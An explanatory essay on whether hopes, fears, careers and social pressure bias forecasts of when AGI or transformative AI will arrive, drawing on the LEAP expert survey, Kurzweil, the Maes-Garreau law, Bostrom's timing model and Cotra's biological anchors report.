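# Motivated Reasoning and Personal Meaning in AI Timeline Forecasts

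## What a timeline forecast is and how a personal stake could distort it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect on the world. The two levels used most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasters also have a personal stake in the answer, such as a career, a circle of friends or a hope of living longer. People disagree about whether that stake distorts forecasts. Some think it makes them too early and some think too late, while others think knowledge, selection and professional rewards adequately explain the differences between forecasts.

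### How far apart the forecasts are

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the kind policymakers would tend to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The survey also goes to about 1,400 members of the American public and to 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

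*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the AGI forecasts that the panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

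In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He had earlier given it a 50% chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, and that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

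Part of the gap between Legg's forecast and the panel's comes from their different definitions of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. LEAP's definition is much stricter. It requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Legg also defines a more demanding "full AGI", which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033, still more than fifteen years before the panel's 2050.

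The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much, but one possibility is that the occupations group first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

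The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers were given a probability and asked for the year by which it would be reached, and the other half were given a year and asked for the probability. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Researchers were assigned to the formats at random, so personal stakes cannot explain the difference.

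Sometimes, though, comparing definitions makes a disagreement look larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The AI they forecast must beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder than beating LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's conditions on price and commercial release could add some delay, but hardly decades. The timing of the forecasts is probably a better explanation for part of the gap. The AI Futures forecasters revised their dates after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The LEAP panel had answered six months earlier, and nobody knows how much the same news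 would have changed its forecasts.

Even people who have read the same news and use the same definitions disagree. Lifland and colleagues think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the same event a less than 50% chance of happening that year, and lists six different things that people count down to, from a particular capability to the death of everyone. Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but has since grown less comfortable with that position (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One objection is that the findings cover only the automation of AI research. METR did not examine the next step,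 from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability everywhere, which people with later dates often expect to depend on data from other fields.

These are ordinary arguments about evidence. A personal stake could still affect which of them a person finds convincing.

### A forecast as a distribution

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. People often report only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but this leaves out much of the forecast. For example, an imaginary forecaster who holds exactly the LEAP experts' median answers would give the years 2039, 2050 and 2065, all on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100. This forecaster gives that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by each year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

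| By the end of | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance passes 50% somewhere around 2057, not in 2050. So this forecaster could truthfully tell one audience that there is a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, and another that AGI will probably not arrive before the late 2050s. A personal stake might therefore affect which number a person quotes without changing the underlying distribution. It might also shift every date in the same direction, or raise the chance of a very early arrival while barely moving the median. Someone who looks only at medians would miss that last change.

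Transformative AI has its own distribution, which may differ from the one for AGI. In the same survey, experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect will reach one of the top two levels of a ten-level scale of technological importance. The lower of these is a "technology of the millennium", and Murphy and colleagues put the Industrial Revolution in this class. The 20% figure for AGI by 2039 comes from medians rather than an average, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some experts expect a transformed society before AGI.

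### Kinds of personal stake

A personal stake is the part of someone's purpose, identity or hopes that depends on whether or when transformative AI arrives. The simplest example is a stake in one's own life's work. A researcher who has spent twenty years on machine learning would presumably like that work to succeed, and to see it happen before retiring.

Few personal stakes depend as directly on when AGI arrives as the hope of a longer life. A sixty-year-old who believes advanced AI will find treatments for ageing might be saved by AGI in 2040, but AGI in 2080 would come too late.

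Membership of a community works differently, because it can push a forecast toward whatever date one's friends and colleagues accept, whether early or late. In a group where most people expect AGI by 2030, a member who says 2070 may lose some standing or have to defend the number repeatedly. Someone who says 2030 may have the same trouble in a university department that regards AGI as marketing.

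Some people believe that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. They feel called to prevent this and have arranged their lives around it. Most of them would be relieved to learn that AGI was a century away. Yet an early date makes their work urgent, and a late one might make them wonder whether they should have done something else. Hope could also pull their forecasts later, because a later date leaves more time to succeed.

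Finally, AI can threaten a person's livelihood or self-image. A translator may fear losing income, while a mathematician with a secure post may worry more that a rare skill will no longer set them apart. Both would find it comforting to believe that AI will come late, or never be much good at the part of the job they value.

Wanting AI to come soon is only one of a forecaster's possible motives, and it can conflict with the others. A safety researcher who has publicly forecast AGI by 2028 may dread the event and still want to have been right about it. They may also want to matter, by being alive and well placed at a decisive moment. All three motives could affect the forecast, and the dread might well pull against the other two. Saying that someone "wants" short timelines therefore means little unless it is clear which motive is meant.

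### Bias, error and noise

An error is the difference between a forecast and what happens. Bias is error that leans the same way across many forecasts, and noise is scatter that does not. Suppose that AGI, on some agreed definition, arrives in 2040, and that three people had given medians of 2030, 2034 and 2038. Their errors are 10, 6 and 2 years, all on the early side. The average forecast is 2034, so the bias is 6 years early. The rest is scatter around that average. For squared errors the parts add up exactly:

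mean squared error = bias² + variance

Here that is 36 + 10.7 = 46.7. Averaging the three forecasts removes the scatter but leaves the bias unchanged, so a large panel does not remove bias caused by a wish that most of its members share.

Before the event, an observer sees only the spread and cannot split it this way. Murphy and colleagues divided the variation in LEAP's early forecasts differently, and found that 51% came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. Disagreement on that scale means that many of the experts must turn out to be wrong by a fair amount, but it does not show which ones, or whether any of them were biased. A forecaster can also be badly wrong without bias, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

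### Motivated reasoning and related effects

Motivated reasoning means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence so as to reach a conclusion that one wants for reasons other than its truth. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which separates accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal use the methods that seem most likely to find the right answer, while people with a directional goal use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want. Kunda also argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would seem reasonable to an outsider. Such justifications are easy to find in AI forecasting. A researcher who hopes for early AGI might accept a record benchmark score at once, but look hard for faults in the test when a new model does badly. Either reaction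 could be sensible by itself, but the difference in standards would reveal the motive.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, is narrower. It means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, and it doesn't require an elaborate argument. The sixty-year-old who hopes for treatments against ageing would show it by estimating a 40% chance of AGI before 2040 when the same evidence would have led them to 25% without that hope.

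Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group or their self-image. An academic long known as a critic of AI hype might explain away each new advance because accepting it would change how colleagues see them. This academic may have no wish about when AI arrives. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether wishes and identities change predictions.

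A selection effect can produce the same pattern without any distorted reasoning. It occurs when a group's views differ from others' because people who already held those views joined it. At a conference on the risks of AGI, for example, people who expect AGI in 2150 are unlikely to attend, so a survey of attendees will yield early dates even if every one of them reasoned perfectly. Good response rates do not solve this problem. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to their survey at similar rates, which suggests that the answers are a fair sample of AI researchers' views but does not explain why those people became AI researchers.

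### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them happen. The same test works for dates and quantities. LEAP asks panellists for a 25th-percentile forecast, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. If they are well calibrated, about a quarter of the outcomes over many questions should fall below these values. With a persistent desirability bias, the events a forecaster hopes for would happen less often than the forecaster predicted.

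The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades individual forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 25% forecast scores about 0.56. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and about 0.06. To score a timeline forecast this way, one must first set a date and define the event. Legg's 65% forecast for minimal AGI before 2028 will score about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before then and about 0.42 if it does not.

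The score rewards honesty, at least on average. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, then

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for giving a forecast *f* that differs from the true chance *p*, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose the true chance is 10% and wishful thinking raises a forecast to 25%. The expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.1125, an increase of 0.15², or 0.0225.

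That penalty is small compared with the swings from luck. If the unlikely event happens, the wishful forecaster beats the accurate one by about 0.25, eleven times the average penalty for the bias. On these numbers, the expected gap between the two forecasters would reach twice its standard error only after about 64 independent questions. The first arrival of AGI, on any one definition, is a single event, so any test of forecasters' records has to rely on nearer and more numerous questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, does this for 18 months of AI progress. Such a test has to assume that someone's habits on those questions carry over to the dates they care about most.

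## The view that personal stakes make forecasts too early

The argument that personal stakes pull AI forecasts forward has four premises:

1. Some forecasters have a large personal stake in advanced AI.
2. The evidence about when it will arrive is ambiguous.
3. When evidence is ambiguous, a stake can steer how people judge it.
4. The stake these forecasters have favours early dates.

If all four hold, these forecasters give earlier dates than they would with nothing at stake. Their dates could still be right, or even too late. Suppose a forecaster would have said 2045 with no stake but says 2038 because they hope to live longer, and AGI arrives in 2033. The hope would have made the forecast more accurate.

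Some forecasters openly say they have a large stake in AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google, expects human-level AI by 2029 and hopes it will help him live indefinitely. Other stakes come from fear. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes people who ask whether it is ethical to have children now, or who see no point in saving for retirement because of AI. Remarks like these show that some people have large stakes, but not how many forecasters do. People can also have a stake in AI without having a stake in when it arrives. One person who replied to Valentine had been working hard on "world-saving infrastructure" since about 2015, and expected to work about as hard if their timeline were five years shorter or fifteen years longer.

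The evidence about dates is ambiguous. Rewording a question can move the answer by decades, and informed people who use the same definitions still disagree. Waiting a year or two may not settle much either. Another person who replied to Valentine works with language models professionally and thinks AGI is about one breakthrough away, yet expects the next few years to look similar in many ways whether AI is heading for catastrophe or about to stall. Some forecasts can already be checked, though, and one of Kurzweil's was wrong. Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, recalls Kurzweil's 2009 claim that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty.

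A personal stake can bias a forecast more easily when the evidence is ambiguous. Kurzweil's main argument is a "law of accelerating returns", under which each technology helps people build the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He supports it with a list of milestones, from the first cells to the computer, that come increasingly close together. Becker objects that the list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, germ theory and the railway, and that recent history always looks more crowded because people remember more of it. Someone who wanted the trend to continue could easily pick milestones that fit it.

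But Becker doubts that Kurzweil left anything out deliberately, and blames a limited view of history, which people with no stake in AI also have. Kurzweil also reports the same trend in milestones that fifteen other sources chose, so his own wishes probably did not produce it. A questionable reading of ambiguous evidence is therefore not by itself a sign of motivated reasoning. Experiments are needed to measure how much wishes change predictions.

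The claim that personal stakes push forecasts toward early dates is harder to support than the rest of the view. People give two quite different reasons for it, hope and dread.

### Hope of living to see it

Kurzweil's father Fredric, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. According to Becker, Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to this loss, and told *Rolling Stone* in 2009, "I've made an issue of overcoming death." Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots would collect from his brain and those of others who remember Fredric. He could then talk to the resulting program. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he and his daughter Amy have already used AI to connect with Fredric.

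Kurzweil also hopes to avoid death himself. "My first plan is to stay alive," he said in a 2024 interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*. He takes about 80 pills a day and hopes to reach "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress gives people back at least a year of life for every year that passes. In the interview he predicted this for the early 2030s, when he will be in his early or mid-eighties. He expects the singularity, a merging of human and machine intelligence, around 2045, when he would be 97. If these advances came ten or fifteen years later than he expects, he might not live to benefit from them.

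Kurzweil's hope did not necessarily produce his dates. He was already forecasting human-level AI for 2029 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, so if hope set that date, it did so about two decades ago and has not moved it since. He has been less consistent about longevity escape velocity, which he put at 2029 in a 2024 talk, rather than the early 2030s. His fallback is to have his body frozen until later machines can revive some version of him. He told an interviewer that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but he does not think it would end his chances.

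In about 2007, the technology writer Kevin Kelly published *The Maes-Garreau Point* on his blog, *The Technium*. He defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. According to his Maes-Garreau law, "most favorable predictions about future technology" will fall before that point.

Kelly named the law after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau. For a talk in 1993, Maes compared the dates by which people had publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds into computers with the years those people would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the years matched for everyone she had looked at. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Garreau noticed the same hope about other technologies.

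With a researcher's help, Kelly collected forecasts of the singularity. In about half of them, short of the "most" in Kelly's law, the forecaster would live to see it, assuming a lifespan of 100 years. This pattern is much weaker than the one Maes reported, because Maes found dates bunched near the end of a normal life, while any date before death fits Kelly's law. A 30-year-old could expect the singularity in ten years or in sixty and fit the law either way. Many forecasts would fall inside such a wide window without any wishful thinking.

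Kelly, who shares the hope of living forever, also suggested an explanation other than wishful thinking. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they picture the future within their lifetimes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that if fear of death is the cause, the law should apply mainly to events that could save a person's life, such as mind uploading, and less to human-level AI. AI Impacts found almost no relation between forecasters' ages and the dates they predicted for human-level AI.

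*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bears on how much an early date could be worth to someone who shares this hope. It considers when people should want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive if only the interests of those now alive count. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, compares developing it to heart surgery that might kill the patient, who will die of the disease without it.

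In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of disaster, launching immediately raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on how much success would raise life expectancy. If the increase were only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would drop to about 33%.

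Bostrom's model also shows why the date itself matters. It assumes each person faces a constant yearly risk of death until superintelligence arrives. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years then has an 88% chance of surviving a five-year wait and a 61% chance of surviving a twenty-year wait. For someone with a life expectancy of ten more years, the chances are 61% and 14%. An older or sicker person therefore has much more to gain from an early date.

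Even so, people who accept the model need not want superintelligence as soon as possible. When a launch would be very risky at first but safety research is progressing, Bostrom finds that waiting is better, usually for less than ten years. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The paper leaves out future generations, so a reader who cares mostly about them could want a much longer delay.

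Bostrom discusses what would be desirable and makes no forecast. A reader could accept every step of his argument and still expect superintelligence in 2090. The paper shows that a person can have a large and reasonable stake in an early date. That stake becomes a bias only if it changes what the person expects. It might instead lead them to work on AI, fund it or argue against a pause, and so actually bring the date forward.

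### Dread of what is coming

Desirability bias would lead people who fear AI to expect it later, so anyone who thinks dread makes forecasts earlier needs a different mechanism to explain the effect.

Valentine suggests that some people in the community around LessWrong may carry pain from early childhood, before they had words for it. In his account, they cannot recognise it as pain, so it affects how they see the world, and they express it by describing the world as terrifying. When others agree that AI is terrifying, they feel a little heard but not comforted, so they have to make their descriptions more frightening. Valentine's parents had seen earlier scares come and go, including warnings that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and his father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world.

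A friend of Valentine's compared the result to a Shepard tone, an illusion made from several tones an octave apart, all sliding upwards. As the highest fades out, a new one fades in at the bottom, so the sound seems to rise forever without getting any higher. By this comparison, talk about AI risk seems to become ever more urgent while really going round in a loop. Valentine accepts that AI has advanced and that the danger may be real, but objects to the desperation. Valentine proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when the essay appeared in June 2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom.

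In the first reply, Oliver Habryka objected to the date. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so reaching January 2028 without AGI would hardly count against their forecasts. He said *AI 2027* was unusually early and got more attention than forecasts of later dates. Its authors had also stated that their own medians were somewhat later than 2027. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) describes a similar gap on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely time for AGI was around the end of 2027 but the median was 2031. If 2028 begins without AGI, that most likely date will have been wrong, but at least half of the probability will still lie ahead.

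Valentine conceded that 2028 was a less useful checkpoint than the essay had assumed. The discussion also showed that the argument was ambiguous about whether dread changes the dates forecasters believe or only helps the most frightening forecasts spread. In the second case, the public would hear mostly early dates even if no forecaster were biased. Valentine was concerned with both, and said in a reply that gloomy predictions seem to spread more easily simply because they are gloomy.

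Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. By the time of the discussion he gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than before, and said it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen again. That is evidence that he did not wish for early dates, but it is weaker evidence against Valentine's mechanism, which does not require such a wish.

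So far, forecasts have not moved as Valentine expected. Valentine guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but that AGI was still just around the corner. By November 2026, Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. But growing alarm would also fit the Shepard tone analogy. Valentine recognised this difficulty and asked how anyone could tell whether alarm was rising because the danger was growing or rising by itself. One way to check is to measure AI systems directly, because people's fear does not raise a model's score on a fixed test.

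Others doubted that trauma could explain much. One commenter found it implausible that so many accomplished researchers would lay out arguments, collect data and conclude that AI is dangerous because most of them had a childhood trauma. The commenter also doubted that trauma would distort their judgement on this subject but not on others where their success could be checked. Another commenter claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet had much longer timelines. Valentine answered that trauma was only one example of how people could become fixated on doom regardless of the truth.

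Other explanations are more ordinary. The commenter with longer timelines suggested that people want company, and that worrying together about short timelines gives them some of the shared purpose they lack. Someone else suggested that believing in a coming catastrophe can be an excuse to put off unpleasant but manageable problems, such as overdue bills. The excuse works better if the catastrophe is close, so it would favour early dates. The wish for company would favour them only in groups that already expect AI soon.

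Valentine grants that if nothing like this is happening, that might be hard to prove, and that readers who are confident in their reasoning could sensibly ignore the idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction". One commenter proposed a test that could be run before 2028. The commenter argued that timelines matter more to people's emotions than to their plans, while the reverse is true of research into how AI models work. If people give timelines more attention than their practical importance deserves, that supports Valentine. The commenter's impression was that many people in AI safety, probably a majority, do so. The test would need agreement on how much timelines matter in practice. It would also measure only attention, and someone can be preoccupied with a date without having misjudged it.

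### Comparisons with religion

Critics compare both hope and dread about AI to religious belief in the end of the world. *Singularity Schtick*, a column from around 2010 on Scientific American's former blog network, calls the singularity the "rapture of the geeks", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, describes Kurzweil's vision as a "secular eschatology", a non-religious doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate. In Sarosiek's view, Kurzweil's confidence in the dates 2029 and 2045 comes more from a conviction that progress must accelerate than from evidence.

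Some enthusiasts have noticed the likeness too. In a 1986 novel, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea of the singularity, called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in the year 2000 coincided with what he saw as objective evidence for a singularity. Max More, who co-founded a movement devoted to overcoming human limits, said in 1994 that people have a deep need for transcendence and that technology was about to meet it.

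The comparison with prophecy does identify a motive, since a promise of escape from death would appeal to many people whether or not the evidence was good. This is a reason to check the arguments for it carefully. Past failures of dated prophecies add some reason for doubt, but they are a weak guide to AI unless the earlier prophets had comparable evidence, and most had no measurements of what they were predicting.

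The comparison also gives almost no information about when AI will arrive, because it can be made whatever AI can do. The *Scientific American* column and Sarosiek's review made much the same comparison about fifteen years apart, although AI had changed enormously in between. The column attributes its scepticism to checking Kurzweil's claims against what was happening in science, rather than to the likeness. It argues that neuroscience and genetics kept uncovering more complexity than he allowed for, and that argument can be checked against later research.

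Becker, a strong critic of Kurzweil, warns against dismissing a forecast because it sounds too dramatic. Early in 2020, when the United States had only a handful of COVID-19 cases, he read a pseudonymous tweet predicting hundreds of thousands by the end of March. The prediction seemed so unlikely that he looked for a mistake, but he found none, and within weeks it had come true.

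## The view that personal stakes make forecasts too late

The argument for a late bias shares three premises with the argument for an early one: some forecasters have a large personal stake in AI, the evidence about dates is ambiguous, and a stake can influence how people judge ambiguous evidence. Its fourth premise is instead that the stakes favour late dates, because people have a skill that AI would devalue, a belief that human thought is special, plans that assume an ordinary future, or a public reputation for scepticism.

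Few people expect AI to save them from death, but most have a job, a pension or children at school, and have made plans that depend on the world in 2045 looking roughly like today's. If such stakes bias forecasts, the bias could be very common, but it could also be weak and may not always shift forecasts in the same direction.

### What people could lose

A translator five years from retirement needs AI to stay mediocre for only five more years, while one aged 25 needs about forty. If the wish to keep a livelihood biased forecasts, younger workers should give later dates than older ones. The hope of living to see AGI would produce the same pattern, because older people need it sooner, so comparing forecasts by age would not distinguish the two biases. AI Impacts found almost no relation between forecasters' ages and their dates, which is weak evidence against both, although people who publish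 AI forecasts are not typical workers.

Fear can also make an event seem more likely. Someone who dreads losing their job, for example, may notice every report of layoffs and vividly imagine being laid off. A threat to people's livelihoods therefore pushes their forecasts later only if it makes them avoid thinking about the threat.

A belief that human thought is special would mostly affect the chance that AGI arrives at all. An expert on the LEAP panel who held it might lower the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 without moving the median of 2050. People can also hold on to the belief despite new evidence if they keep raising the standard for AGI. One commenter on the blog *Astral Codex Ten* argued that ten or twenty years ago anyone would have called a program AGI if it could write poetry, describe images and write code. Another agreed, and thought people had changed the term's meaning because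 they had expected something more exciting. But people may also raise the standard simply because they have learned that these tasks need less general ability than they once assumed.

The wish for an ordinary future more clearly favors later forecasts. Doubt about a forecast of 2050 is a reason to take both 2035 and 2070 more seriously. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander describes critics who instead notice that a forecast could be wrong and conclude that everything will stay "fine and normal". Someone who responds to doubt only by moving the forecast later needs a further reason, and that reason could be a wish.

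The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points to another sign that people have not faced what they already expect. Many become much more worried about AI when they try a new model, even though they could have predicted that it would be better than the last one. Carlsmith was writing about risk, but the same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will impress them, and knows that they would then raise their forecast to 30%. Even if a disappointing model would lower it to zero, the average of their possible future forecasts is 0.8 × 30% = 24%, so their forecast should already be at least 24%. A wish for normality could explain why it is too low, but so could a failure of imagination.

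### The cost of sounding strange

Some of the pressure towards late forecasts is social. In a forum debate about timelines, one commenter granted that the AI safety community leans towards early dates, but thought that most other people lean late because of an "anti-weirdness heuristic". They want to be taken for sober sceptics and fear sounding like crackpots. The commenter suspected that the pressures towards late dates are stronger overall, but preferred to settle questions about dates by examining the arguments directly.

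The rewards for being right may also be lopsided. In the forum post *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI*, a writer who enjoys saying "I told you so" observes that someone who predicts doom can be embarrassed for being wrong but never get credit for being right, since nobody would be left to give it. This is a reason to avoid predicting catastrophe, but it applies much less to predicting AGI, because someone who correctly forecasts AGI for 2028 can enjoy the credit if people survive.

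Social pressure might change what forecasters believe, or only what they say. A reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) describes a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this private. They feared that other groups would hear AI was important and get involved without believing it was dangerous. Secrecy like this would make public forecasts lean late even if private ones did not, and the motive would be strategy rather than embarrassment.

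### How small biases could add up

A researcher who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI alignment has argued on LessWrong that motivated reasoning is stronger in this field than its members realise. In this account, a thought that threatens a comfortable belief feels slightly unpleasant, and people turn their attention elsewhere before they have consciously considered it. The same avoidance can affect how people choose, judge and remember evidence, frame the question, and decide which experts to trust.

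The essay puts typical effects at around 10% for several of these steps. If all five shifted the odds by 10% in the same direction, together they would shift them by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. Someone who would otherwise give a 50% chance of AGI before 2040 would then give 38%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that nothing corrects them.

The same multiplication applies equally to early dates, and the essay does not say which way the field leans. It mentions hope for a bright future, loyalty to a group, and pride in being farsighted or able to face doom. A forum commenter who reports years of research on bias adds that most people who expect doom like technology. The commenter admits to a "huge temptation" to overrate arguments that AI is safe in order to say "let's build it!" That temptation would lower a person's estimate of the risk, but it would not obviously make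 their dates later and might make them earlier.

People who expect disaster sometimes say they would be relieved to be wrong. If they mean it, that wish should push their forecasts later. Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two ways of being wrong. Forecasters would presumably be glad if the disaster did not happen and their forecast still looked reasonable for its time, but it is less clear that they would be glad to learn the forecast was unreasonable when they made it. The same distinction applies to a sceptic who would love AI to cure diseases but would hate to have misjudged it.

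### Cotra's biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* at Open Philanthropy in 2020. In a 2021 interview about the report, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She based her estimates on biological comparisons, ranging from the brain activity in one human lifetime to that of all animals in evolutionary history. She then projected the growth of "effective compute", which is the available computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Her median estimate for when effective compute would reach the required amount was about 2050.

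Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and her median fell to about 2040. The main reason was that she lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She reasoned that AI that automates AI research could soon produce AI that automates the rest of science. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

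Alexander blames the late date mostly on one parameter, algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared later data from the research group Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

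Cotra had little evidence and relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot yet aim directly at a system that nobody has built, as they can at a narrow benchmark. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on the subject and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

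A simplified calculation shows how much that judgement mattered. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, a trillionfold increase. At constant growth rates, it would take this long to cover:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's estimates | 3.6× | 22 |
| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate unadjusted | 4.7× | 18 |
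| The same, with actual algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7× | 12 |

A wish to sound sober could most easily have influenced the adjustment for slower progress, but that adjustment accounts for less than four of the ten years. Most of the rest comes from the lack of better data.

A commenter on Alexander's article suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. In the commenter's view, if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter was describing the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deliberate deception.

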